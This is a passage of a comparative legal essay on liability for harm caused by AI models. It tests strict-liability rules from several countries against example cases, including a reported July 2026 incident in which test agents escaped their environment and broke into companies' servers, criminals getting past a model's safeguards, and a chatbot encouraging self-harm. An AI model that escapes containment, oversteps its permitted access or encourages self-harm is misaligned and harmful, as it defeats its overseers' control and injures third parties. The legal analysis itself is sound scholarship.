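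Bonamini would use the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that imposes safety duties according to risk, to help decide which AI systems fall under Article 2050. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts, or if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants or running critical infrastructure. Bonamini would bring high-risk systems closer to Article 2050 and leave minimal-risk systems to the general fault rule. Barcellona, whose treatise Bonamini cites, goes further and would apply Article 2050 to all the specific risks of using AI. Barcellona reasons that AI systems work in a standardised way, partly escape control, produce immediate and irreversible results and may keep changing as they learn.

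Albanese, another scholar whom Bonamini cites, objects that a high-risk system under the AI Act is not necessarily a dangerous activity under the Civil Code. This is a fair point, because software that ranks job applicants may treat them unfairly but does not cause accidents as explosives do. Albanese adds that a provider who neglects the risk management required by the Act is at fault anyway, so the victim can rely on Article 2043. That would not help the victim if the provider had followed all the rules.

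Bonamini's solution has the same gap as Izhaev and Kuteynikov's scheme. It might well cover the clinic's system for reading test results, but the hospital in the misuse case would probably have to prove fault. The Italian judgments Bonamini discusses offer little guidance because they concern matters such as AI-written pleadings and the use of algorithms to recruit teachers.

### Similar clauses in Portugal, Hungary and Brazil

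Article 493(2) of the Portuguese code of 1966 is almost a translation of the Italian clause. It releases a defendant who proves that he took all the precautions the circumstances required. But Portuguese lawyers treat it as a presumption of fault, and Article 483 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it, so Article 493(2) only reverses the burden of proof. A developer with thorough test records would therefore have a better chance of avoiding liability in Portugal than in Italy.

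Section 6:535 of Hungary's 2013 code imposes strict liability on anyone who carries on a highly dangerous activity, unless he proves that the damage had an unavoidable cause outside that activity. A storm might qualify, but unexpected output from the developer's own model would not, because it comes from within the activity. The person liable is the one in whose interest the activity takes place. With a hosted model, this could be the developer, the deployer or both. In the modified-model case, the obvious defendant would be the clinic that runs its own copy.

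Brazil also imposes strict liability, and its clause is the broadest. Article 927 of the 2002 code applies when the activity that the defendant normally carries on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The word "rights" can include privacy and property as well as health, so the clause covers stolen data more easily than Estonian law does. But nearly every business puts somebody's rights at some risk, so Brazilian judges have to decide how much risk is enough, and a developer cannot easily predict what they will decide.

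Peru is moving towards the Italian model. Most Peruvian scholars regard the existing Article 1970 as imposing strict liability, but Riccio reports that its new version adds a defence for those who prove that they took suitable measures. He thinks this defence is less demanding than Italy's, which requires all suitable measures.

### The German closed list

Liability in Germany generally requires fault. Strict liability comes from separate statutes on railways, motor vehicles, aircraft, nuclear plants, power lines, pipelines, medicines and genetic engineering, among other things. Courts refuse to extend these statutes by analogy, however similar the danger.

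In two German cases, the courts refused to extend strict liability to a new danger, and parliament did so only later, too late to help the claimants. In August 1908 a storm tore one of Count Zeppelin's airships from its moorings at Echterdingen, and a spectator was among the injured. The Imperial Court held in 1912 that the strict liability of railways did not extend to airships, and parliament made aircraft operators strictly liable in 1922. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the rule for gas and electricity lines to a burst water main, and parliament added water pipes a few years later.

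There are good reasons for leaving the decision to parliament. Companies know in advance which activities carry strict liability, and a statute can also require insurance and set a new limit on damages, which a judge extending an old statute by analogy could not do. German road traffic law already combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a limit on damages for automated cars. The keeper is strictly liable, as with any other car, but the limit for death and injury in one accident rises from €5 million to €10 million if the automated driving function caused it.

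German law attaches strict liability to things such as cars and power lines, and the software that controls them makes little difference. Liability for harm caused by a general-purpose model therefore depends on what the model is connected to. If it drives a car, the car's keeper is strictly liable. If it breaks into a hospital's network, no statute on dangerous activities applies, and the hospital has to prove fault.

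### The Principles of European Tort Law

The European Group on Tort Law, a private association of scholars, proposed a narrower general clause in its non-binding Principles of European Tort Law (2005). Under Article 5:101, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for damage that is characteristic of its risk. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when the operator takes all due care, and if it is not "a matter of common usage". A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be serious.

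The common-usage condition excludes driving because a large part of the population drives, even though driving is dangerous. It would probably exclude using a chatbot too. Training a frontier model is not common usage, since only a few companies can do it, and neither is testing one for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The victim in the test-escape case could therefore satisfy this condition, while the parent in the chatbot case would have to persuade the court to consider the developer's activity rather than the user's. If enough people download and run a dangerous open-weight model, running it becomes common usage and the article no longer covers them, even though the danger has spread.

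Article 5:102 allows courts to recognise further categories of strict liability by analogy, for comparable risks, unless national law forbids this. German law forbids it, so the article would have changed nothing in Germany.

### European proposals for AI

In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies. *An Approach to Some EU Initiatives on the Regulation of Liability* (Martín-Casals, 2022) discusses the difficulties that the group identified in its 2019 report, including AI systems' autonomy, opacity and dependence on outside data and updates. Martín-Casals notes that when people delegate tasks to AI, control over the risk moves from users to manufacturers and operators.

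The expert group wanted strict liability for technologies that operate in public spaces and could typically cause significant harm, such as drones and driverless vehicles. It distinguished the frontend operator, who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from the backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The group said that whichever operator has more control over the risk should be liable.

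The developer of a hosted frontier model would often be the operator with more control. In the modified-model case, the clinic with its own copy would be liable, because a developer that only published the weights provides no continuing support. But the group was thinking mainly of machines that move in public, so a model that only produces text would probably have remained under fault liability, whoever controlled it.

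On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament went further and called on the Commission to propose a regulation on claims against operators of AI systems. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions and included a draft regulation. Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems, which an annex would list, would have been strictly liable unless force majeure had caused the harm. They would have needed insurance, and their liability for one operation of a system would have been capped at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss.

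The draft made frontend and backend operators jointly liable, except for backend operators already covered by product liability law. A developer and a deployer could therefore both have been liable for a general-purpose model, but they would have been strictly liable only if the model was on the list. For AI systems outside the list, the draft presumed the operator was at fault unless it proved due care. Even a careful operator would have had to pay if an outsider caused the harm by interfering with the system and the victim could not trace the outsider or recover any money from him. The hospital could have relied on this rule if getting past a model's safeguards counts as interfering with the system. In the test-escape case, the limits would have mattered if the model had been on the list, since a single agent can damage many companies at once.

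The Commission chose a milder approach. Its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, of 28 September 2022, kept national fault liability but made claims easier to prove. The European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes two main changes: courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and a rebuttable presumption would have helped victims with causation. Riccio explains that a claimant seeking disclosure would first have had to show that the claim was plausible and make all proportionate efforts to obtain the evidence from the defendant.

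Under this directive, the developer, deployer or user of a general-purpose model would have been liable only if at fault. The hospital would still have had to show what was wrong with the developer's safeguards, and it could not have obtained a disclosure order under the directive unless the model counted as high-risk. A September 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI. The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October.

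Between those dates, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study that Parliament's legal affairs committee had requested, argued for strict liability for high-risk systems. Bertolini thinks victims should not have to work out which of several companies caused the harm. They would sue a single operator, the one that controls the system and profits from its use. That operator could insure, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain. He also suggests that the law could refer to the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer" instead of an operator. He thought adopting the directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because it would have brought little benefit and stood in the way of a better law.

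Bertolini's proposal would help the patient in the modified-model case. The clinic controls the system and profits from it, so she could sue the clinic without having to separate its mistakes from the developer's. Replacing "operator" with "provider and deployer" would probably make no difference to her, because under the AI Act anyone who turns a system to a high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties. The clinic would be both provider and deployer, and the developer would pay only if the clinic could recover from it.

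The proposal would help the victim of an escaped test agent much less. The AI Act does not apply to testing models before release, and a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is very capable. If the new regime adopted the Act's categories, it would leave both the test-escape and misuse cases to national law.

### Is AI itself dangerous?

Bertolini had earlier questioned whether a law on "AI" makes sense at all. In *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!*, the Spanish translation of a 2022 article, Bertolini (2025) argues that the term covers too many different things, from toothbrushes and cameras to medical diagnosis and driverless cars. Its meaning also keeps changing, since people stopped thinking of spam filters and search engines as AI once these became familiar. European legal systems already have different liability rules for doctors, financial intermediaries and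 drivers, and the reasons for the differences still apply when these people use AI. Bertolini therefore prefers separate rules for particular technologies. He criticises Parliament's 2020 draft for drawing an artificial line between high and low risk, and for creating so many possible defendants that they would end up suing one another.

Quesada Páez (2026), in *La atribución de responsabilidad civil por actos de sistemas autónomos*, likewise rejects a general rule of strict liability for the mere use of AI. She proposes that Spain apply strict liability to defective AI products and hold professional users liable if they breach legal or technical duties of care.

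The objection is convincing against a statute that treats a toothbrush and a frontier model alike. It also applies to the modified-model case, because the danger lies in relying on software to read medical tests, and a narrow diagnostic program could make the same mistake. It is much weaker against a statute limited to frontier models, because there are few of them and a legislator could define them by their capabilities without defining AI. A rule that took effect only once a model was put to a particular use would have applied too late to help the victims of OpenAI's test.

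Colombian lawyers have approached the same question through the idea of a "dangerous thing". They start from Article 2356 of the Colombian code, on which the courts base liability for dangerous activities. Real Castellanos, in *The Presumption of Fault in Civil Liability*, complains that most lawyers interpret the article as a presumption of fault, yet still hold a defendant liable if he proves that he was not at fault. The result is close to strict liability.

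Vargas Tinoco (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial, ¿una "cosa peligrosa"?*, asks whether AI is a "dangerous thing" under Colombian law. He accepts that it can be a "thing", since Colombian law recognises things without physical form, though he finds the word too crude for something that can learn and reason. It is harder to decide whether AI is "dangerous". In many judgments, Colombian courts look for machinery, energy or destructive force, and by that standard AI is dangerous only when it controls something like an aircraft. In others, they ask whether the activity may harm people even if those in charge act with the greatest prudence, or whether its effects are unforeseeable. These criteria suit AI better, and Vargas Tinoco would apply them according to how autonomous the system is. Software that only carries out its user's commands would not be dangerous in itself, but a system that reinterprets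 its orders or widens its own range of action could be.

On this view, much as under the Russian test, the agent in the test-escape case is probably a dangerous thing, while the model in the misuse case probably is not. The escape at OpenAI happened only months after Vargas Tinoco wrote, in late 2025, that AI beyond human control was more a possibility for the future.

He also questions whether liability for such a system would be strict. If developers have a duty to build AI that does no harm, the harm itself may show that they did their work badly, and the claim would then rest on fault. This argument is less convincing because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so an agent may escape even from a test that competent engineers designed with care.

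## French liability for things in one's custody

Under the first paragraph of Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable for damage caused by things in their custody (*garde*), whether or not those things are dangerous. The victim need not prove fault, and the custodian cannot escape liability by proving that they took care. The Russian, Italian and American rules all depend on some idea of special danger, so a court applying them to a general-purpose model has to decide how dangerous the model is. A French court could skip that step, but it would have to decide whether a model is a "thing" and who has custody of it.

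### One sentence of the Civil Code

Judges built the whole rule on part of one sentence in what was then Article 1384 of the 1804 Civil Code. The drafters seem to have meant it only as an introduction to the specific rules that followed, as Cuvelier, de Callataÿ and Delforge (2021) explain in *L'absence de principe général de responsabilité du fait d'autrui en matière aquilienne*. For most of the nineteenth century, people injured by machines therefore had to prove fault.

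The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, changed this in *Teffaine* on 16 June 1896. A bad weld had caused a steam engine to explode on a tugboat, killing a mechanic. The court held the boat's owner liable even though nobody could show that the owner had been careless. It was no defense that the engine's builder was to blame or that the defect was hidden. The rule survived, although the 1898 statute on industrial accidents soon removed workers' claims from its scope.

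On 13 February 1930, the court's combined chambers decided *Jand'heur*, a case in which a lorry had knocked down and injured a girl. They held that the custodian of a thing is presumed liable and can rebut the presumption only by proving force majeure or another external cause for which he is not responsible. He cannot rebut it by proving that he was not at fault or that the cause of the accident is unknown. The thing need not have an inherent defect, and the presumption applies even if a person was steering it.

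The *Franck* decision of 2 December 1941 settled who the custodian is. A thief had stolen Dr Franck's car and run a man down. The court held that Dr Franck was no longer the car's custodian because the theft had deprived him of its use, direction and control. These three powers are still the official test. Parliament removed road accidents from the rule in 1985, but *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas* (Denizot, 2026) confirms that the code's text on custody has not changed since 1804.

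### What the thing has to do

Scholars have tried to narrow the rule, some by limiting it to dangerous things and others by distinguishing things that move by themselves from things that people handle. The courts rejected both ideas, according to Delebecque's university course *La responsabilité du fait des choses*. The rule covers land and movable objects, whether moving or still, and the courts have applied it to the floor of a flat.

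Under the French rule, a court need not decide whether to judge a general-purpose model as a whole or only by the use that did the harm, a question that troubles Russian and Italian lawyers. It does not matter that most customers use the model for harmless tasks such as summarising leases. But the rule would apply equally to a spelling checker, so Bertolini's objection to laws that treat toothbrushes and driverless cars alike would apply to it too.

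In principle, the rule also covers every kind of damage except damage from accidents that have their own legislation. Hugging Face's costs of investigating a break-in would therefore be easier to recover in France than in Estonia.

The thing must have been the instrument of the damage. Courts readily presume this when a moving object hits someone. If the object was still, the victim must show that it was abnormal in some way. In 2012 the Cour de cassation rejected the claim of a man who had tripped over a low concrete wall outside a shop, because the wall was in good condition, painted white and easy to see. In a 2023 case, a seven-year-old fell from the fifth floor of a block of flats and struck his head on a metal rod at the end of the banister, where a protective ball was missing. The banister had not caused the fall, but its abnormal state was enough to make the co-owners' association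 liable.

An agent that breaks into a company's servers plainly plays an active part, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot does. Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée »*, thinks Article 1242 could apply to AI systems, but warns that victims will struggle to prove abnormality because the algorithms are so complex. This is a serious problem for the patient in the modified-model case, since a missed disease may look like any other misreading. It is less serious in the chatbot case, where a judge can tell from the conversations whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm, without knowing how the model works. The banister case also helps the parent, because the chatbot need not have been the origin of the user's distress.

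She may have more trouble with the French rule that a claimant who has a contract with the defendant must normally sue under that contract. A user who accepted the developer's terms might therefore be unable to rely on Article 1242, though her parents, who did not accept the terms, could rely on it for their own loss.

### Who has custody of a hosted model

The owner is presumed to be the custodian unless he proves that custody passed to someone else. In principle this seems easy, because since 1984 the law has not required a custodian to understand what he is doing, so even a small child can be one.

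In practice owners rarely succeed in showing that they had lost custody. Denizot, who teaches at Le Mans, collects examples. A man bought a ladder for a woman, brought it to her home to hang curtains and fell off. The Cour de cassation held in 2002 that she was the custodian, although she had never touched it. In 2020 it held that the owners of an airgun still had custody when a friend's eleven-year-old son found it in their cellar and hurt himself while the adults were upstairs. Delebecque explains that they could have locked the gun away or kept the boy out of the room. Denizot concludes that the court recites the three powers from *Franck* and then finds the owner liable no matter who was holding the thing. She approves of the result because owners create a risk for their own benefit and can insure against it.

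According to Delebecque, an owner who lets someone else use a thing keeps custody as long as he can still control how that person uses it. One of his examples is a vehicle hired out with a driver. In the case he cites, which Jourdain (2007) discusses, a tanker lorry hired out this way exploded while delivering liquid gas and destroyed a hotel. The lorry's owner had kept custody of it.

A developer that hosts its own model is in much the same position, because it can still refuse requests or withdraw the model. In the misuse case, it would probably remain the custodian even though the criminal typed the instructions. In the chatbot case, the user would not be the custodian, just as the man on the ladder was not.

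This last point matters because custodians cannot claim for injuries that their own things cause them. Denizot remarks that French people are therefore better off using their neighbours' ladders and lawnmowers than their own. The same oddity would arise with chatbots. Someone harmed by a hosted chatbot might have a claim against its developer, but if she had downloaded the same model and run it at home, she would be its custodian and would have no such claim.

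In the test-escape case, OpenAI might argue that it lost control of its agents, as Dr Franck lost control of his car. But there was no thief who took over the agents. Article 1243 is a better comparison, because it makes an animal's owner liable even if the animal has strayed or escaped. Denizot uses that article to criticise *Franck*, and it fits an agent that got out by itself even better than it fits a stolen car.

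Courts accept a transfer of custody more readily when a professional takes charge of the thing, such as a jockey who trains someone else's horse. A developer could argue that custody likewise passes to a company that builds the model into its own service, for example by running a counselling chatbot and writing its instructions. Denizot dislikes these rulings because they assume that an expert ought to have kept the thing under control, which is an argument about fault. The developer would also have to explain what it had given up, since it could still alter the model or cut off access. Custody normally belongs to one person at a time, but courts have sometimes found joint custody, for instance when minors smoked together and their discarded cigarettes started a fire. A judge could also find that the developer and the company share custody of the model.

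### The liquid oxygen case and open weights

Under the ordinary test, whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model would have custody of it. In the modified-model case, the clinic would therefore have custody, just as it has possession under Article 1079 of the Russian code. But a French statute of 2002 generally makes clinics liable for medical care only if they were at fault, and this special rule would probably displace Article 1242. The patient would then have good reason to look for a way to hold the developer liable.

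In the liquid oxygen case, a cylinder of liquid oxygen exploded while a carrier was unloading it, and experts never found out why. The carrier held the cylinder but could not examine what was wrong inside. On 5 January 1956 the Cour de cassation held that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else stays liable unless that person also received every means of preventing the harm it might do. The manufacturer ended up liable as custodian.

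Berthold Goldman had already set out the theory in his 1946 thesis, which divided custody in two. The maker has custody of the thing's structure and is liable for what goes wrong inside it, while the user has custody of its behaviour and is liable for how they handle it.

Courts later applied this to exploding bottles. In *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a cider bottle had injured a shop employee, and the appeal court dismissed her claim because only her own testimony showed that it had burst spontaneously. The Cour de cassation quashed the decision because the bottle was dangerous in itself and she therefore did not have to rule out an outside cause. According to a 2004 note accompanying the English translation, courts presume an internal defect when the exact origin of the harm cannot be found, and the custodian of the structure has to disprove it. Such a presumption would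 greatly help people harmed by a model whose workings nobody can fully explain.

But the court has applied the theory of divided custody narrowly. In 2003 it refused to divide the custody of cigarettes, and confined the theory to things that have a dangerous dynamism of their own and an internal defect. (The Italian court reached the opposite result on tobacco six years later, under Article 2050.) So danger, which is irrelevant to the general rule, matters when the victim wants to hold the maker liable. A legal handbook from Éditions ENI suggests that the designer of a thing with its own dynamism may be liable in place of the user or owner. An agent that keeps working for hours after a single instruction resembles a bottle under pressure. Software that reads a test result when a doctor submits one is closer to a cigarette, because neither does anything until someone uses it.

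Even if the clinic's model passed this test, the developer would point out that the clinic had retrained it. A carrier cannot rebuild an oxygen cylinder, but retraining changes the model's parameters, the nearest thing it has to a structure. The developer would argue that the clinic had received every means of preventing the harm, since it could test and alter the whole model. The patient could reply that the clinic did not know what data the developer had used, and that nobody can tell from a model's parameters that it will miss a disease. Her reply is strongest if the original model makes the same mistake on the same test result.

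With a hosted model, dividing custody between structure and behaviour could help the developer. In the misuse case, the developer could claim that it had custody only of the structure, that the structure was sound, and that the criminal was responsible for the behaviour. The hospital would answer that the safeguards are part of the structure and that they failed. But the hospital would do better to avoid the theory and rely on the developer's continuing control of the whole service, which makes the developer of a hosted model look much more like a custodian than a developer that has published its weights.

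Métais describes a different version, in which the structure is the physical machine and the behaviour is the algorithm. This would divide liability between the hardware manufacturer and the software developer but, as he points out, it does not work for AI without a physical body. Goldman's version avoids this problem because it separates the inside of a thing from what people do with it, and with a model the fault can lie in either.

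### Does anyone control an autonomous system?

Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis at Liège, argues that the concept of custody fails entirely for systems that learn. The developer chooses the architecture and the training data, the deployer adds data and perhaps retrains the system, and the user influences the output through requests. No one has all three powers, and the system may change its behaviour after release without anyone intervening. Meunier considers joint custody, which Belgian law accepts for the common parts of a block of flats. It would spare victims the search for the true custodian, but it would treat people with very unequal powers as equals. He also considers separating custody of the system's structure from custody of its behaviour, but thinks it impossible in practice to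 tell which part of a wrong answer came from the original model and which from later data.

He is right about the clinic, but some AI systems involve fewer parties. George notes in *L'adaptation des régimes existants* (2022) that the final user may help design and train a system or may passively receive a finished service. The parameters of a hosted frontier model normally stay fixed until the developer changes them. In the July escape, a single company had built the model, set the task and switched off the safeguards.

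French law has never required custodians to be able to predict what a thing will do, which answers the remaining objection that even this company could not predict what its agents would do. Denizot argues that strict liability depends on being able to use and direct a thing, not on mastering it, because a court that asks how well the custodian mastered it is really looking for fault. In *Teffaine*, the tugboat's owner was held liable despite having no mastery over a hidden weld. In 2023 the Cour de cassation held a company liable after a guest at a reception slipped on a snow-covered path on its land and became paraplegic, even though another path had been cleared.

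### The custodian's defences

A custodian cannot use a model's unpredictability as a defence either. The Cour de cassation reaffirmed in 2021 that force majeure must be external, unforeseeable and irresistible, and a model's output is not external to the model. A government reform project would instead define force majeure as an event beyond the defendant's control that appropriate measures could not have prevented. An AI developer would argue that an escaped agent fits this definition. Courts would have to reject that argument, because accepting it would remove liability in the cases where a thing gets out of control.

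A criminal, unlike the model's output, is external to the developer. Railway rulings suggest how a court might treat him. In 2016 the court refused to fully excuse the French national railway when a man was hurt trying to climb back onto a departing train. The railway often met this behaviour and could have put staff on the platform or fitted different doors, so the man's fault only reduced his award. In 2018, however, the court fully excused two transport companies for attacks on passengers by third parties. The misuse case looks more like the 2016 case, because developers know that people try every day to get past their safeguards. It is less certain whether they could have stopped this particular attempt.

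Russian law provides a separate and complete defence when the victim intended the harm. Under French law, a user's self-harm would fully excuse the custodian only if it was unforeseeable and irresistible. Otherwise, a court could at most reduce the award. A developer whose chatbot talks to very large numbers of distressed people could hardly call self-harm unforeseeable. The developer also could not argue that the user had accepted the risk, because the Cour de cassation abolished that defence for claims based on custody in 2010.

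### Is a model a thing?

Article 1242 refers to "things" without qualification, and the courts have refused to distinguish between kinds of things, which favours including software. Simonyan (2021), in *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle*, a thesis defended in Lyon, describes liability for things as potentially adaptable to AI and fault-based liability as unsuited to it. But the leading cases concern physical objects such as engines, cars and bottles, and a judge could fairly doubt that the set of numbers that makes up a model is a "thing" in the same sense.

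The French government's reform draft of April 2016, available in English in Dejean de La Batie (2016), *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*, would have settled the matter against the victim. It would have written the *Franck* test into the code and limited the rule to tangible things. The draft never became law. Knetsch (2022) observed that tort reform seemed to have become a low priority, and the old text was still in force in July 2026. Developers may cite the draft as a sign of how lawyers understand the rule. A victim can answer that adding the word "tangible" would have been unnecessary if the code already excluded intangible things.

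Belgium has limited custodians' liability to tangible things, a change that France only proposed. Belgian courts had created a general rule from the same sentence in 1904, but only for defective things. Article 6.16 of the new Belgian Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, makes the custodian of a tangible thing liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. A thing is defective if it lacks the safety people may legitimately expect. Meunier traces the word "tangible" to an amendment to the bill of March 2023, which had said only "things". Members of parliament wanted to clarify the text in line with Belgian case law, which already excluded intangible things. Some scholars had hoped to bring software within the old rule, and the amendment ended that debate.

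The Belgian rule still covers driverless cars and surgical robots, but not chatbots. This can produce arbitrary results. The patient could call a scanner a defective thing if the clinic's program came built into it, but she probably could not make that claim about an office computer if the clinic had downloaded the same program onto it.

The claimant might argue that the thing is the computer, since every model runs on a machine and a server that sends out attacks is arguably defective. But this argument could lead to the wrong defendant. Developers often rent their servers from a cloud company, which could then be liable as custodian for a model it knew nothing about.

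### Custody claims against producers

European law creates another obstacle. A 1985 directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and France put it into its code in 1998. In *González Sánchez* (2002), a Spanish patient infected through a blood transfusion wanted to rely on older, more generous national rules. The EU Court of Justice held that the directive leaves no room for a general liability regime with the same basis as its own. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) note in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that victims can still use regimes with a different basis, such as fault or the seller's warranty against hidden defects.

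Custody of the structure seems to have much the same basis as product liability, since it too makes the manufacturer pay, without fault, for something wrong inside the product. According to a course at the Université d'Orléans, lawmakers adopted special regimes such as the one for defective products partly to displace the judge-made liability of custodians. Some writers have considered Goldman's division obsolete since 1998, according to the note on the cider bottle. On 11 July 2018 the Cour de cassation likewise held that a custody claim against a producer, once the product is in circulation, necessarily rests on a lack of safety, so the victim must use the product liability rules instead.

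The Court of Justice returned to the subject on 26 March 2026 in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a French case about a vaccine given in 2003. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) explains that a victim may sue for fault alongside product liability, for example because the producer left a product on the market despite knowing of its defects, but the fault must be different from the defect itself. The Advocate General had also said, in an earlier advisory opinion, that the fault must not consist exclusively in defectiveness (EU Law Analysis, 2025). Neither the judgment nor the opinion dealt with custody, but a claim based on custody of the structure would be hard to reconcile with their reasoning.

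The obstacle will grow under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026. According to its recitals, states still may not keep stricter rules on matters within the directive's scope, but claims that do not concern a manufacturer's liability for defects survive. One example is the strict liability of operators for damage from genetically modified organisms. Someone harmed by a hosted model could build on that example by arguing that the developer is liable because it operates the model, and would be equally liable if another company had made it. The argument is reasonable, but the 2018 ruling counts against it whenever the operator is also the producer, as is usually the case with frontier models.

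The exclusion does not apply to the test-escape case. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so it had not put that model into circulation, and the 2018 reasoning does not apply to a product still in the laboratory. A French company whose servers the agents had entered could therefore sue OpenAI as the agents' custodian. The company would have to persuade the court that an AI agent counts as a thing, but it would not have to prove that the test was dangerous or that anyone had been careless.

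## Abnormally dangerous activities at common law

Almost thirty years before *Teffaine*, English judges held people liable for dangerous things that escaped, but only when they escaped from land. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in July 1868, two mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir above some disused mine workings. The builders were careless with the old shafts they found, and when the reservoir filled, water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the mill owners liable even though they had apparently taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in it.

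The court adopted a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated earlier in the case. Under this rule, anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. Blackburn's examples included cattle, water and the fumes of an alkali works. He would excuse a defendant if the escape was the claimant's fault or, perhaps, an act of God. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, confined the rule to "non-natural use" of land.

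Taken literally, Blackburn's words describe the test-escape case quite well, although English courts no longer read the rule so broadly. OpenAI kept its agents for its own purposes, and they were harmless to others only as long as they stayed inside the test environment.

### The narrowing of the rule in England

In *Cambridge Water* (1994), solvents from a tannery seeped down to the water table, and the claim failed because nobody could have foreseen the damage. The House of Lords narrowed the rule further in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A pipe supplying a block of 66 flats failed without anyone's negligence, and the escaping water made an embankment collapse, leaving a high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company sued the council for the cost of making the main safe and lost.

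Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, required the claimant to show that the thing posed an exceptionally high risk if it escaped and that the defendant's use of the land was extraordinary for its time and place. Piping water to flats met neither requirement. The thing must also pass from one occupier's land to another's. The rule protects interests in land, so it does not cover claims for death or personal injury.

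Those conditions rule out nearly every claim in the four test cases. The two patients and the chatbot user suffered personal injury. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into lost control of data and accounts, which are not interests in land. In the misuse case, the developer could also rely on the defence that a stranger caused the escape.

Lord Bingham considered abolishing the rule, as the High Court of Australia had done in 1994 by absorbing it into negligence. He kept it for the small number of cases in which liability without fault seemed just, although he thought few if any claimants in the previous sixty years had won by relying on it alone. *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works* quotes Lord Hoffmann's harsher conclusion that all the effort judges and writers had devoted to the rule had "brought forth a mouse".

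Lord Bingham also would not extend the rule to new dangers. He agreed with Lord Goff, who had said in *Cambridge Water* that imposing strict liability for high-risk operations should generally be left to Parliament, because a statute can identify the activities covered so that people know their legal position. Germany leaves the matter to its parliament for much the same reason. An English victim of an escaped AI agent would therefore have to prove negligence until Parliament acts.

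### The two American tests

The American doctrine also grew out of *Rylands*, but it depends on how dangerous the activity is, and the claimant need not own land. Each state has its own tort law. Judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 520 of the Second Restatement, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, sets out in full, tells a judge to consider six factors:

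- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or chattels (movable property);
- (b) the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

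The judge weighs these factors together as a question of law, without the jury. Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces them with two conditions, both of which the claimant must satisfy. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The Principles of European Tort Law contain a very similar test. Common usage defeats a claim under the Third Restatement, as Ramakrishnan points out, whereas a judge applying the Second could still call a common activity abnormally dangerous if the other factors were strong enough.

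Under either version, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. Russian courts similarly do not apply strict liability to harm caused by the door of a parked car.

### The tank car in Chicago

American law students commonly learn the test from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). Cyanamid had made acrylonitrile in Louisiana, loaded it into a leased tank car and handed the car to a railway. In January 1979 the car began to leak in a switching yard in a Chicago suburb. Acrylonitrile is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic, and about 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. Nobody was hurt. The state ordered the yard's operator to clean up the leak, which cost just under $1 million,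 and the operator sued Cyanamid.

The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. He gave most weight to the location, since the yard adjoined a residential area. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was common usage because it happened almost every day. The judge replied that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile by tank car.

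On appeal, Judge Richard Posner reversed this decision. He began with factor (c). Negligence is the normal rule, and he saw no reason to abandon it if careful people can avoid the accident. Strict liability is useful when they cannot, because it gives them a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. His example was an 1822 case in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that ran to help trampled the crop. Nobody then knew how to steer a balloon safely, so more care would not have helped, but the balloonist could have flown over open country.

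Posner thought the tank car was different because acrylonitrile does not corrode its container and a well-maintained car hardly ever leaks. Somebody had been careless, and the evidence could still be examined. He contrasted this with a Washington case in which a petrol tanker had exploded, possibly destroying any evidence of negligence. He also rejected rerouting the chemical around Chicago, since American railways meet in big cities and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track.

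Posner also doubted that the yard company had sued the right defendant. The company complained about the transport of acrylonitrile through a city and never alleged that making the chemical was abnormally dangerous. Courts do not impose strict liability on the railways that carry such cargo, because the law obliges them to accept it. Posner saw no reason to pass the liability back to the shipper, who could hardly be expected to study railway routes. Makers and shippers usually escape the doctrine in this way, because the dangerous activity, if there is one, is carried out by someone later in the supply chain.

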